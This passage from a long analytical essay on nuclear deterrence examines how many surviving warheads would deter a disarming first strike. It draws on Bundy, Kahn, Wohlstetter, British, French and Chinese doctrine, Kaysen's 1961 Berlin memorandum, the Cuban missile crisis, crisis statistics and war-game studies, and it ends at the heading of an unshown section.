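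Bundy introduced existential deterrence in the 1980s, while writing about the American Catholic bishops' letter on nuclear war for The New York Review of Books and other publications. As Schwartz and Derber report it, he held that changes in either arsenal left deterrence "essentially unaffected" unless they truly threatened the survival of one side's forces. He was describing two countries that would each keep "large numbers of thermonuclear weapons" even after the strongest possible surprise attack, so his argument has little bearing on whether five warheads would be enough. The basis for that claim is his 1969 sentence about one city.

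### What one warhead does to a city

Writers on this subject have tended to use very large bombs as examples. Schwartz and Derber describe a 20-megaton explosion destroying Chicago, but no missile in service today carries a warhead close to that size. The most common American submarine warhead, at 90 kilotons, is a better test of whether a few warheads are enough.

The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1979 that a one-megaton air burst would knock down most houses within about seven kilometres. Blast distance scales with the cube root of yield, so a 90-kiloton warhead would do the same within a little over three kilometres, an area of about 30 square kilometres, or half of Manhattan. One such warhead would destroy the centre of a large city and kill hundreds of thousands of people, but much of greater New York or Shanghai would still be standing, except where fires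 spread. "One bomb, one city" is therefore an exaggeration for the biggest cities and today's smaller warheads. Still, even a ten-kiloton explosion in New York could kill as many as 500,000 people, according to an estimate cited by Boyd.

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the original of the essay that Loosbrock reprinted, also objected that a "quite modest civil defense" could keep the damage from ten delivered bombs within tolerable limits. Moving people into shelters or out of cities saves lives, but an attacker that wants surprise can't do it before striking. The movement would warn the victim, which could then send its submarines to sea and its missile trucks out of their garrisons.

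### Whether any gain is worth a city

Herman Kahn, another RAND analyst, thought Bundy's kind of argument confused a terrible outcome with the worst one. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he printed a table of "tragic but distinguishable" postwar states, which paired two million American deaths with one year of economic recovery, 20 million with ten years, and 80 million with fifty. He argued that if the big cities were destroyed, the rest of the United States could rebuild them. He also asked Americans how many American lives they would give to honour the promise to defend Europe. After about 15 minutes of discussion, most answers fell between 10 and 60 million.

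Those answers are the most direct evidence that anyone's threshold lies far above one city, but they are weak evidence because the people answering bore no responsibility for the decision and Kahn was leading the discussion. They were also assuming that the Soviet Union had already attacked Europe, so they were judging how much they should sacrifice to keep a promise. A leader considering an unprovoked disarming strike has no such promise to keep. The recovery table estimates only whether a country could rebuild, and a leader could accept all of its estimates and still be unwilling to lose Chicago.

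Matthew Kroenig made the best-known recent case for damage limitation in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). He argues that leaders care how many cities they would lose, so the side that would lose fewer can push harder in a crisis. In an earlier study of 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, he found that the side with more warheads got its way more often. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), finding that nuclear states were no better than others at forcing concessions by threat. There are so few crises to count that the results depend heavily on which ones researchers include and who they judge to have won.

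Kroenig is right that losing two cities is better than losing twenty, but that doesn't mean a leader would accept losing two. A president could refuse to start a war that would destroy two cities and still, if war came anyway, do everything possible to keep the number from reaching twenty. Damage limitation makes L smaller in the inequality above, but cutting it from twenty cities to two changes the decision only for a leader who thinks the prize is worth more than two cities and less than twenty. Bundy thought no such leader was in office in Washington or Moscow. Kahn and Kroenig need to show only that the stakes can sometimes rise that high, not that such leaders are common.

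Ward Wilson (2008) disputes this argument, contending that nuclear deterrence relies on faith in the "decisive leverage" of threatening cities and that the evidence contradicts that faith. Two cases from the Second World War are strong evidence for his view. American bombers had burned more than sixty Japanese cities by August 1945, but Japan was still fighting. The Soviet Union lost around 27 million people and did not surrender.

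But neither government had chosen those losses. Japan's leaders did not expect to lose sixty cities when they attacked Pearl Harbor, and Stalin did not choose to be invaded. These cases show how much a government will endure in a war it cannot easily leave. Deterrence depends on the losses a leader would accept beforehand, while he can still decide not to attack, and these cases are poor evidence of that.

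### What leaders seem to believe

Bundy's history *Danger and Survival* (1988) examined nuclear decisions from Roosevelt onwards for evidence of how leaders thought. According to Stanley Hoffmann's review in The New York Review of Books, its main finding was that every president realised sooner or later that he could not treat nuclear weapons as ordinary ones. Bundy concluded that a leader weighing nuclear war thinks less about what he can do to the enemy than about "what such a war might do to his own country", to his power and to his place in history.

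Boyd tries to infer how much nuclear damage leaders will tolerate from what they spend to prevent it, as economists infer tastes from purchases. The United States has paid for radiation detectors at nearly 500 border crossings and airports in the former Soviet Union, and for about 1,400 at its own ports, to stop even a single smuggled bomb. President Obama said that one nuclear weapon exploding in a city would devastate "our very way of life". Boyd reasons that leaders who fear one terrorist bomb this much must also fear one retaliatory warhead. If so, any state that can detonate one nuclear weapon in an American city may be able to deter the United States.

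Boyd considers the reply that leaders accept more risk when more is at stake, but doubts that one person could hold such different attitudes. The reply is stronger than he allows. A terrorist bomb brings its victim no benefit, so it makes sense to spend heavily on preventing one. A leader could do that and still run some risk of losing one city to avoid losing thirty. Boyd's evidence shows how much Americans will spend to keep a bomb out, which is only loosely related to how much risk of one they would accept to avoid a greater loss.

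The size of the arsenals is the obvious evidence against Bundy, but it doesn't show that leaders would have accepted a single nuclear explosion at home. By Boyd's count, each superpower still deployed more than 10,000 long-range weapons at the end of the Cold War, which seems excessive if its leaders thought one bomb on one city decisive. But a government can also buy too many weapons out of caution, rivalry between services or fear of looking weak. McNamara had used his own percentages largely to turn down requests for weapons.

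Payne objects that nobody knows how much retaliation is enough to deter, and that the amount varies with the opponent, the moment and the dispute. He adds that every American administration for five decades has rejected the minimum standard. He is right that the amount is unknown, but his conclusion is advice to a defender. Like McNamara's percentages, it is a deliberate overestimate, so it doesn't show how much retaliation an enemy would actually accept. An attacker also knows its own tolerance better than the defender does.

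Studies of how nuclear war might start often leave out leaders' choices. *Politically Unthinkable* asks whether nuclear-use scenarios would still look plausible if their writers included the political decisions behind them. Many of these writers assume that a leader will fire once the military advantage is large enough, a way of thinking Bundy criticized in 1969.

### Weapons owned and weapons that arrive

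Eleven years before Bundy's essay, the journalist Richard Rovere made a similar claim with numbers. He wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, each with a missile, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, attacking would still appeal only to "an insane adventurer".

Wohlstetter's answer is still the best criticism of this argument. His main objection was to Rovere's assumption that the ten hydrogen bombs would arrive, rather than to the claim that they would deter. Ten thousand missiles against ten airfields is a thousand per airfield. Even if each bomber had a separate base and a shelter that could survive anywhere outside the bomb crater itself, Wohlstetter put the chance that one would survive at around one in a million. A few bombers might be in the air when the attack came, but they would have to get past alerted defences. Judging by the public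 record, American bombers then spent about 4 per cent of their time flying, some of it without bombs or full tanks.

Albert Wohlstetter's six hurdles for a second-strike force were much the same as the steps from stockpile to arriving warhead, plus safe and affordable peacetime operation. An attacker could study all six for years and exploit the one the force was least likely to clear.

Schwartz and Derber reply that technology has overcome his objection. The United States sent its first Polaris missile submarine on patrol in 1960, and they argue that even one surviving submarine could destroy the attacking country. Their argument settles the case of Rovere's ten bombers, but Wohlstetter's distinction still applies to any force whose owner cannot keep submarines safely at sea, and it would apply to the submarines too if an attacker learned to find them.

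He also disputed the idea that uncertainty must deter an attacker. A defender may not know how accurate the enemy's missiles are, but the enemy knows much better. "It is important not to confuse our uncertainty with his," he wrote. The attacker can also wait to strike until the defender's alert is low or its submarines are in port.

The physicist Kosta Tsipis, whom Schwartz and Derber quote, answered that the attacker is badly uncertain too. Nobody has ever fired hundreds of missiles at a thousand silos. The plan depends on dozens of assumptions that no one can test, and everything has to work the first time. The attacker also cannot be sure that the victim will wait to be hit before launching. A study by analysts at the Brookings Institution and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory set aside several of these doubts. It assumed that the attacker's missiles were perfectly reliable and destroyed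 every silo they attacked, and that the victim was caught at ordinary readiness. Given the arsenals of early 1986, at least about 3,000 warheads would still have survived.

That result settles the question for the superpowers of 1986, but not for a small arsenal. According to Boyd, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated in 2006 that an American attack had a "well above 95 percent" chance of destroying all 20 of China's silo-based ICBMs. Boyd argues that the attacker would still be in danger, because a country with fissile material left could build a bomb and send it by ship or truck. Such retaliation is possible but slow, and the attacker would have months to use its advantage and search for the material.

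Uncertainty may also give a leader good reason to refuse a first strike, even when told that it would probably succeed. Ben-Haim points out in *Uncertainty and Deterrence* that a planner may reject the option that looks better because it is far more uncertain, and choose one that looks slightly worse but is less likely to surprise. The same reasoning can favour attack, though, if the leader thinks that waiting while a rival grows stronger is more uncertain.

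Leaders have taken some risks despite a small chance of nuclear war. Schwartz and Derber argue that both superpowers repeatedly acted in regional conflicts in ways their leaders knew could end in nuclear war. But those leaders expected to be able to stop at each step before anyone fired a nuclear weapon, and a leader who orders a disarming strike has given up that chance.

### The standards Britain, France and China set

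Three countries with far smaller arsenals had to decide in practice how little was enough.

For much of the Cold War, Britain considered the ability to destroy one city, Moscow, enough to deter the Soviet Union. Officials called this standard the Moscow criterion, and British forces had to be able to meet it alone. Britain could count on having only one submarine at sea, with 16 Polaris missiles, which was enough to meet the standard until the Soviet Union put interceptors around Moscow. Britain then spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a package of decoys and hardened warheads that entered service in 1982. Destroying one city had come to require a whole submarine's missiles, because Moscow was the only city with a missile defence.

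In 1978 the diplomat Antony Duff and the defence ministry's chief scientific adviser, Ronald Mason, led a study for James Callaghan's government on what should replace Polaris. Their report, now declassified, set out alternative definitions of unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union:

- destroying the main organs of government in and around Moscow, including the underground bunkers;
- damaging Moscow, Leningrad and some other large cities so badly that they ceased to function;
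- doing the same to Leningrad and about nine other cities, leaving out Moscow and its defences;
- causing grave damage, short of breakdown, at about 30 targets outside Moscow's defences.

The foreign secretary, David Owen, thought this too demanding. He argued that the prospect of around a million Soviet deaths would be enough, and that cheaper cruise missiles could provide it. None of these people had better evidence about Soviet leaders than McNamara did. But they had to pay for every warhead and satisfy themselves that the result would deter a superpower, and their estimates of what was enough ranged from one city to about thirty targets. A well-known American guess from 1961, which Payne quotes, falls in the same range, putting the threshold nearer to ten cities than to two or fifty.

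French strategists tied the necessary damage to what an attacker could win. General Pierre Gallois argued in the 1950s and 1960s that France could deter the Soviet Union without matching it, by threatening more harm than conquering France was worth. In the inequality above, G is small because France is a limited prize, so a smaller L is enough. Hoffmann describes the French force as insurance in case the American protector faltered. Wohlstetter thought Gallois was far too optimistic about the ability of dispersed missile sites to withstand nearby explosions. France later put most of its warheads on submarines.

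Gallois's reasoning works best against an enemy that wants territory. It is weaker against one that attacks out of fear, because that enemy wants to remove a danger to itself and cares little about France's value as a prize. French doctrine has also since moved away from openly threatening cities. In a February 2020 speech, President Macron instead promised unacceptable damage to an aggressor's political, economic and military centres of power.

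China relied on the smallest force for the longest time. It tested a bomb in 1964, and forty years later it still had only about 20 silo-based missiles able to reach most of the United States, with their warheads in storage. In a 2010 article in *International Security*, M. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros found that Chinese leaders had long believed a small number of surviving weapons would deter. They called the resulting strategy assured retaliation. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar, argued in 2013 that "assured" was too strong, because China could not guarantee that any missile would survive and depended on American leaders being unable to rule out that one would. If he is right, China is the clearest case of a state relying on first-strike uncertainty for its security.

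China no longer seems willing to rely on so small a force. If an American strike had destroyed 90 per cent of its old force of 20 missiles, the remaining two would have faced 44 American interceptors in Alaska and California. The same strike against the 475 ICBM launchers that the Nuclear Notebook now counts would leave about 47 missiles, more than the number of interceptors, if all the launchers were loaded. Silos, mobile launchers, early-warning satellites and preparations to launch on warning all raise the number of Chinese warheads that would arrive. A government that had lost confidence in its weapons' survival would make these changes even if its view of how many had to arrive stayed the same.

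That explanation probably accounts for most of the build-up, but perhaps not all of it. The Pentagon projects that China will have more than 1,000 warheads in 2030, which is a large force for a state that wants only a few to arrive. In a 2023 article, Henrik Hiim, Fravel and Magnus Trøan attributed the changes partly to Chinese fears that the United States might use a few nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan. In such a war, China would want options besides threatening to destroy American cities. Beijing still describes its arsenal as the minimum its security requires, but it no longer relies on an attacker's doubts about 20 missiles to deter a first strike.

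### Leaders at war, and leaders who do not mind the deaths

Bundy compares a nuclear strike with peace, but a leader in a war may not have peace as an option. Suppose a president believes there is an even chance that the enemy is about to launch everything and destroy 40 cities. The expected loss from waiting is then 20 cities. A first strike that leaves the enemy able to land five warheads looks like the better choice, even to someone who a month earlier would have found five, or even one, unthinkable. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on deterrence, described how two sides could reason their way into this position, each fearing an attack because it knows the other fears one.

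Bundy accepted something close to this. According to Hoffmann's review, he allowed that a state might run the nuclear risk if it was desperate to avoid disaster in a conventional war, or if it had a good chance of disarming its enemy. He thought both superpowers had carefully avoided the first situation and had never believed themselves to be in the second. His confidence in 1988 therefore depended on those two circumstances, and it should fall if either changes.

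The argument is harder to apply to a leader indifferent to civilian deaths. In 1978 Bundy made an exception for governments in "a suicidal frenzy of expansion or despair", and gave Hitler's Germany as his example. Mao Zedong told a meeting of communist leaders in 1957 that even if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain and imperialism would be gone. China's policy afterwards was cautious, so he may have been showing off. Payne argues that leaders have often knowingly risked the destruction of their societies for goals they valued more, and that threats to cities would not reliably deter such leaders.

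Such a leader may still care about his own position. Eisenhower said that the men in the Kremlin loved power and took a great risk of losing it whenever they started a war. The first option in the Duff-Mason report was designed for rulers like these. One warhead on the capital and its bunkers might worry them more than five on provincial cities, although a ruler who could leave for a distant shelter before the strike would have less to fear. Where the surviving warheads land may therefore matter more than their number in deterring this kind of leader.

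### Three thresholds

The number of arriving warheads that would be enough to deter differs among the leaders described here, so the later calculations use three values.

| Arriving warheads that deter | What the attacker must achieve | Leader it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| One | No warhead arrives | A leader in peacetime who can simply decline to attack |
| About five | Four or fewer arrive | A leader who believes the country's future is at stake |
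| About a hundred | Fewer than a hundred arrive | A leader who expects nuclear war anyway or cares little about civilian deaths |

The first is the standard Bundy and Boyd held, and it has the best support for a leader in peacetime. The second falls in the middle of York's range of one to ten. Five 90-kiloton warheads on crowded city centres could well kill a million people, which Owen thought was enough to deter an attack.

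The third is close to an upper limit. By the Natural Resources Defense Council's figures, a hundred 475-kiloton warheads would threaten about a fifth of the American population. A hundred 90-kiloton warheads, a full load for one American submarine, would kill far fewer people, though still many millions. A leader willing to attack despite losses on this scale would be accepting what the Pentagon of the 1960s, by its own figures, might have called unacceptable.

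Each threshold also needs a minimum probability that retaliation will reach it. A president who would not trade one city for any gain might still order a strike that carried a one in a thousand chance of losing a city, but would probably refuse if the chance were one in five.

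## What leaders decided when a disarming strike looked possible

Several governments have had a nuclear lead large enough for someone to propose striking first, but none of them attacked. Their restraint gives some evidence about the thresholds of one, five and a hundred arriving warheads, but it can only suggest an upper limit on the number needed to deter. If a leader expected twenty warheads to arrive and held back, twenty may have been enough, or one may have been, or the leader may have had another reason. Only an attack by a leader who expected twenty would show that twenty was too few.

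### Opponents with nothing to fire back

If fear of a few warheads restrains leaders, they should be much more willing to attack an opponent that has none. American presidents faced two such opponents, the Soviet Union until August 1949 and China until October 1964.

The United States had only a small arsenal during its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s. It had nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, none of them assembled, and around 30 bombers able to carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the existing plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from overrunning much of Western Europe.

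President Truman never came close to ordering such a war. In April 1950, the policy paper NSC-68 rejected a surprise attack because it probably would not force a surrender and because many Americans would find it repugnant. That August, Truman's navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to "compel cooperation for peace", and the administration disowned the speech. By then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb but could barely reach the United States with one.

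Before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, it could punish an American attack by sending its army against America's allies. That danger and the moral objection to attacking both held Truman back. They probably also influenced his successors, who had to worry about Soviet bombs as well.

The Chinese case is less complicated by conventional forces, because China's army could not threaten anything Washington valued as much as Western Europe. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the American debate in *International Security* in 2000. In July 1963 Kennedy, alarmed by China's nuclear programme, had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask whether Khrushchev would act against it or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Robert Johnson of the State Department then argued that a few Chinese bombs would change the military balance very little, and that an attack might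 miss some of the facilities. On 15 September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather allow a test than attack without provocation.

The advisers made that decision because they saw little to gain, could not be sure of finding every target, and did not want another war in Asia seven weeks before an election. The number of warheads that might have arrived in retaliation cannot explain it.

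### Kaysen's plan for Berlin

In June 1961 Khrushchev told Kennedy that the West had until December to accept a German peace treaty that would make West Berlin a neutral "free city". American plans for resisting him began with small ground operations. If those failed, the next step was SIOP-62, the main nuclear war plan.

Carl Kaysen, who had recently joined Bundy's staff, explained what that meant in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum of 5 September to General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military adviser. He wrote that the full plan would send some 2,300 bombers and missiles with about 3,400 weapons and kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population. He asked whether this was an appropriate response to the defeat of three divisions on the German border. He also thought Soviet retaliation was inevitable because the attack would be too large to hide. American casualties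 would be 16 million or more, according to the plan's own supporting figures.

He proposed a raid small enough to arrive unnoticed, against 88 aim points:

| Soviet target | Aim points | When bombers would hit it |
|---|---|---|
| Home bases of long-range bombers | 46 | First wave |
| ICBM sites (at most eight, with two points each) | 16 | First wave |
| Staging bases that bombers needed to reach America | 26 | About an hour later |

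The first wave therefore had 62 aim points. Of these, 21 were close enough to another for one aircraft to bomb both, so only 41 bombers had to reach their targets. Kaysen assumed that a quarter of the bombers would drop out or fail on the way, which meant 55 would have to enter Soviet airspace. They would fly low, cross the border at many different places, and drop all their first bombs within 15 minutes. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy* records that American intelligence thought Soviet air defences lost most of their effectiveness below about 1,000 feet. Missiles would have been faster, but the United States had only 189, and Kaysen considered them too unreliable.

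Bombs that burst in the air over airfields and missile sites would produce little fallout. Kaysen estimated that the first raid would kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, and probably not many more than 500,000. The United States would keep most of its force in reserve and warn Khrushchev that it would destroy his cities if he attacked American ones.

Kaysen saw "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success", but he acknowledged that the raid could go badly. He called the allowance for lost bombers "quite arbitrary". There might be more or fewer missile sites than assumed, and some Soviet bombers might be in the air and some submarines at sea. Anywhere from none to nearly all of the Soviet weapons could reach the United States.

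His figures for American deaths are the most useful part of the memorandum for judging thresholds. He estimated that a few megatons on American cities would kill between 5 and 13 million people, or 3 to 7 per cent of the population, because so many Americans lived in New York and Chicago. A few megatons meant a handful of bombs at most, since he assumed that Soviet bombers carried one-megaton weapons and that each ICBM carried seven megatons. He put the whole Soviet force at about 1,640 megatons, so a raid that destroyed 90 per cent of it would have left roughly 160 megatons.

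According to the memorandum's annex, SIOP-62's planners gave an all-weather bomber an average 63 per cent chance of delivering its weapon. They assigned several weapons to each aim point, which gave an average 87 per cent chance that at least one would explode there. At that rate, Kaysen's first wave would have missed about eight of its 62 aim points. The comparison is rough, because his raid relied on surprise and SIOP-62 did not, but by his figures a single missed bomber base could hold about ten aircraft.

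Even a perfect raid on those 88 points would have left Europe exposed to Soviet medium-range missiles. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for these missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries. Kaysen suggested attacking the launchers immediately after the first wave, or relying on the threat to Soviet cities to keep Khrushchev from firing the missiles.

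### What Kennedy and the generals did with it

Taylor gave Kennedy a summary on 19 September. According to Burr's *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (2001), General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, received questions from Kennedy, including whether a limited first strike was feasible. When they met the next day, Power said usable photographs covered only a tenth of the Soviet Union and had already revealed 20 ICBM pads, so there might be many times more. Taylor and General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, disputed this. Power also said that if a general atomic war was inevitable, the United States should strike first.

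Kennedy asked how quickly the Soviet Union could launch its missiles. Lemnitzer answered a week later that it would take five to ten minutes if the missiles were fueled and their crews on alert, and up to three hours if the crews were on routine standby. Kaysen had allowed 15 minutes between the first bomb and the last, so an alert crew with fueled missiles could have launched them before being bombed.

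The generals also disagreed about how many targets there were. On 21 September American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, but the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and put the figure at about 50. *Did the U.S. Military Plan a Nuclear First Strike for 1963?* (The American Prospect, 1994) reports that another estimate later that year put the number of missiles in place at only four, all on low alert. In hindsight, the missile part of the raid would have been easier than Kaysen had assumed. Kennedy could not have known that in September, when his own officers' estimates differed by a factor of up to five.

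Lemnitzer replied to the criticisms on 11 October. He defended SIOP-62 as "far better than anything previously in existence" and promised more flexibility in the next version. He did not object to striking first, which the existing plan already allowed on warning of a Soviet attack, but he offered no smaller way to do it. Burr points out that this left Kennedy with the massive attack or nothing. On 17 October Khrushchev dropped his deadline. He and Kennedy had been exchanging private letters in search of a settlement.

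Kaysen had written the plan for a war in which American troops were already losing. No such war began, so Kennedy never had to decide whether to use it. The case is therefore better evidence of how officials regarded the risk than of what a president would have done. In a draft memorandum on 23 September, McNamara told Kennedy that a full first-strike capability was "almost certainly infeasible", partly because the United States had no prospect of destroying missile submarines at sea.

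Kaysen never thought the raid was a good idea. In a 1986 interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he called it "a back of the envelope calculation" and said he and Henry Rowen, his collaborator at the Pentagon, had only wanted to see what such a plan would look like. Some White House colleagues had criticised them even for drafting one. Kaysen conceded that writing a plan might be the first step towards using it, but thought that having only a plan for an enormous attack might make such an attack more likely.

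### Cuba, where the question was missiles that might be missed

In October 1962 the United States still had far more strategic warheads than the Soviet Union, about 5,000 to 300 by McNamara's later estimate. Kennedy considered attacking the Soviet missiles in Cuba with conventional bombs, which would have been a small disarming strike against launchers within range of American cities.

On 21 October General Walter Sweeney of Tactical Air Command described a plan to fly hundreds of sorties on the first day. According to McNamara's notes, which the National Security Archive (2024) describes, Sweeney admitted that he could not guarantee to destroy every missile. Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the best they could offer was to destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles. The Americans had located about 30 missiles and thought there were about 48 on the island. Taylor's best case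 would have destroyed about 27 and left about 21, and the Americans did not know whether the warheads for those missiles had arrived.

Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Deborah Shapley's biography of McNamara, *Promise and Power* (1993), reports that McNamara decided privately during the crisis that one Soviet warhead from Cuba on one American city was unacceptable. This matches Bundy's threshold, and McNamara reached it shortly before he set the assured-destruction percentages.

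Kennedy seems to have felt much the same. In a recording of a defence budget meeting that December (National Security Archive, *Meeting on the Defense Budget*), he said that the United States could not carry out a first strike without "an inordinate amount of damage", and concluded that nuclear weapons were "only good for deterring". He also said that the missiles in Cuba alone would have been a substantial deterrent to him, which puts his threshold at a few dozen missiles or fewer. These remarks are better evidence than most, because he was arguing with his own advisers about money and had no foreign audience.

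Fear of the surviving missiles was one of several reasons for the blockade. The New York Review of Books notes that an air strike might have provoked the Soviet Union into moving against Berlin, where it was stronger. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. The blockade also gave both sides time, and the United States could still launch an air strike if the blockade failed.

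The prospect of losing a city did not make Kennedy avoid all risk. His speechwriter Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Kennedy accepted those odds to get the missiles out, but he refused an option that seemed more likely to end with some of them fired.

### The 1963 briefing

Each year from the mid-1950s, a small secret staff called the Net Evaluation Subcommittee told the president what a nuclear war would do to the United States and the Soviet Union. Some of its early conclusions were optimistic. In 1958 it estimated that 50 million Americans would die but still concluded that "the balance of strength would be on the side of the United States", according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014). In 1962 it studied two hypothetical wars in 1965, one started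 by an American strike and the other by a Soviet strike, and concluded that the United States would come out ahead in both.

The 1963 study covered possible wars between 1964 and 1968. Its director, General Leon Johnson, presented it on 12 September and told Kennedy that unacceptable damage was unavoidable in a nuclear war. Kennedy asked whether that was true even if the United States attacked first, and whether the losses would be unacceptable to political leaders. Johnson said they would be. McNamara added that no surprise attack his department had studied kept American deaths below 30 million. Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a stalemate.

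The growth of Soviet forces since 1958 only partly explains why the conclusion changed. The earlier studies compared how strong each country would be after the war, and a country could come out ahead on that measure even with 50 million dead. Kennedy was asking whether a political leader would accept the losses. Kaysen later told WGBH that the idea of unacceptable damage was "a bit arbitrary and fortunately we have no experience of it".

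Thirty million deaths are far more than anyone would expect from five warheads of the sizes common today, so the briefing is equally consistent with all three thresholds. But it counts against Herman Kahn's finding that some Americans would accept up to 60 million deaths to honour a promise to Europe, because the officials responsible for that promise were unwilling to accept 30 million.

American intelligence thought Soviet leaders had no better prospects. In an October 1963 estimate, published by the Office of the Historian, it judged that the Soviets were not building a force with which they could attack and expect to reduce retaliation to a tolerable level. In December President Johnson told the National Security Council that nuclear war "would be the death of all our hopes". According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Record of the 520th Meeting of the National Security Council*,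 Johnson was more or less following a draft Bundy had written for him, so the remark is not independent support for Bundy's view.

Military planners still kept pre-emptive attacks in the war plan, and in 1969 the smallest of them would have used about 1,750 weapons, according to the National Security Archive. In the mid-1960s, the planners required a 95 per cent chance of destroying each Soviet nuclear target, which would leave one target in twenty intact on average.

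### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

China had tested its first nuclear bomb less than five years before it came close to war with the Soviet Union. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao Island, in a river on the border, and heavier fighting followed. The Soviet Union had around 10,000 nuclear warheads. China had perhaps 50, for delivery by bombers and by medium-range missiles that could reach cities in the Soviet Far East but not Moscow.

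On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet embassy official in Washington, asked an American diplomat how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear installations. Soviet officials asked other governments similar questions. The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport on 11 September, and in October China agreed to border talks. Chinese leaders were so worried about a surprise attack that they left Beijing for different places and put the armed forces on alert just before the talks began.

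The Soviet estimate of what China could fire back is not public. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, wrote that Marshal Grechko, the defence minister, wanted to remove the Chinese threat for good. According to Shevchenko, General Ogarkov warned that a few bombs would not finish a country as large as China and that using many would risk a world war. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that the Soviet military worried at least as much about a long war against a vast population as about China's missiles. The Americans had also made clear that they would not welcome an attack.

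Michael Gerson, who studied the crisis in 2010 for CNA, an American research organisation, thought Chinese leaders had little faith in their small arsenal as a deterrent. Their behaviour supports him, since they would have had less reason to leave the capital if they had expected 50 warheads to protect them. By Bundy's argument, though, deterrence depended on what Soviet leaders believed, and they had to consider losing Vladivostok.

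If the Soviet leaders seriously considered attacking, China's very small and vulnerable force may have helped to stop them. If they were bluffing to get China to negotiate, which worked, their restraint is not evidence of how much surviving retaliation is needed to deter a strike. A bluff better fits the openness of Davydov's question, since asking it would have been a large risk for a government planning a surprise attack.

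### Do states with more warheads win crises?

Political scientists have tried to look beyond single cases by counting outcomes across many crises. In a 2013 article, Kroenig divided 20 crises into pairs of opposing states and counted each pair once from each side, for 52 observations. He reported that the state with more warheads achieved its goals 54 per cent of the time and the state with fewer 15 per cent.

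Sechser and Fuhrmann used a different sample, of about 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 when one state demanded something under threat of force. Nuclear states got their way about 20 per cent of the time and other states about 32 per cent. Many of these threats were against countries without nuclear weapons, so the study mainly tests whether having nuclear weapons helps. Kroenig's study tests whether having more of them than a nuclear-armed opponent helps, so the two findings conflict less than the public argument over them suggests.

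Kroenig's result is more relevant here, but it is fragile. His data count each pair of states twice, which doubles the sample without adding any crises. It is also debatable whether the Cuban missile crisis should count as an American victory, as it does in his data, because Khrushchev removed his missiles but Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey. In 2022 David Logan reran two of the leading statistical studies with other measures of the nuclear balance and found that the results changed with the measure. Warhead totals are also a poor guide to how many weapons would survive a first strike.

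Even if Kroenig is right, the stronger side did not launch a nuclear strike in any of the crises he studied. Leaders with a nuclear advantage may bargain harder because they expect the other side to back down. That does not mean they would accept the loss of a city.

### Games and surveys

Researchers can vary in an experiment what they cannot vary in history, although the people taking part know that no one will die.

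Surveys have mostly tested moral aversion to using nuclear weapons, and they find less of it than Truman's advisers might have expected. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about destroying an al-Qaeda weapons laboratory. Nineteen per cent preferred a nuclear attack when it was as likely to succeed as a conventional one, and 51 per cent did when it was twice as likely. In a 2017 study by Sagan and Valentino, 56 per cent preferred killing 100,000 Iranian civilians with a nuclear weapon to losing 20,000 American soldiers in an invasion, and 48 per cent still did when the number of civilian deaths was two million.

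Neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but North Korea can. In a 2019 survey by Alida Haworth, Sagan and Valentino, only about a third of Americans preferred a preventive strike on North Korea. That share hardly changed when the expected number of North Korean deaths rose from 15,000 to 1.1 million. The drop from half to a third is consistent with fear of retaliation, but the scenarios differed in too many other ways to be sure. As with Kahn's questions, the respondents also bore no responsibility for the decision.

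Officials have been more cautious when playing leaders in crisis games. Kaysen told WGBH that he played Khrushchev in a weekend game at Camp David, with John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, as Kennedy. The scenario was an uprising in East Berlin, with West German police rushing to help the rebels. The two men conspired to put the uprising down, and the crisis never escalated. Reid Pauly, who studied records of 26 American crisis games from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, found in 2018 that players very rarely used nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none.

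The closest thing to an experiment on expected retaliation is a game that Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran with 580 players and published in 2023. They varied whether each side had a secret cyber weapon that could disable the other's nuclear command, and whether it knew that its own command was vulnerable. Players who feared for their own command did not rush to use their nuclear weapons, though some gave subordinates or machines more authority to launch. But players who had the cyber weapon tended to use it and to plan more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. They were also more confident that the weapon would work than they had reason to be.

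## How perfect a strike must be: the arithmetic of survivors

Like the players who overrated their cyber weapon, any leader planning a disarming strike would have to judge how many enemy weapons would survive an untried attack. That number depends on how many launchers the defender has, how likely the attacker is to destroy each one, and whether the misses are independent or happen together.

### Three hundred launchers

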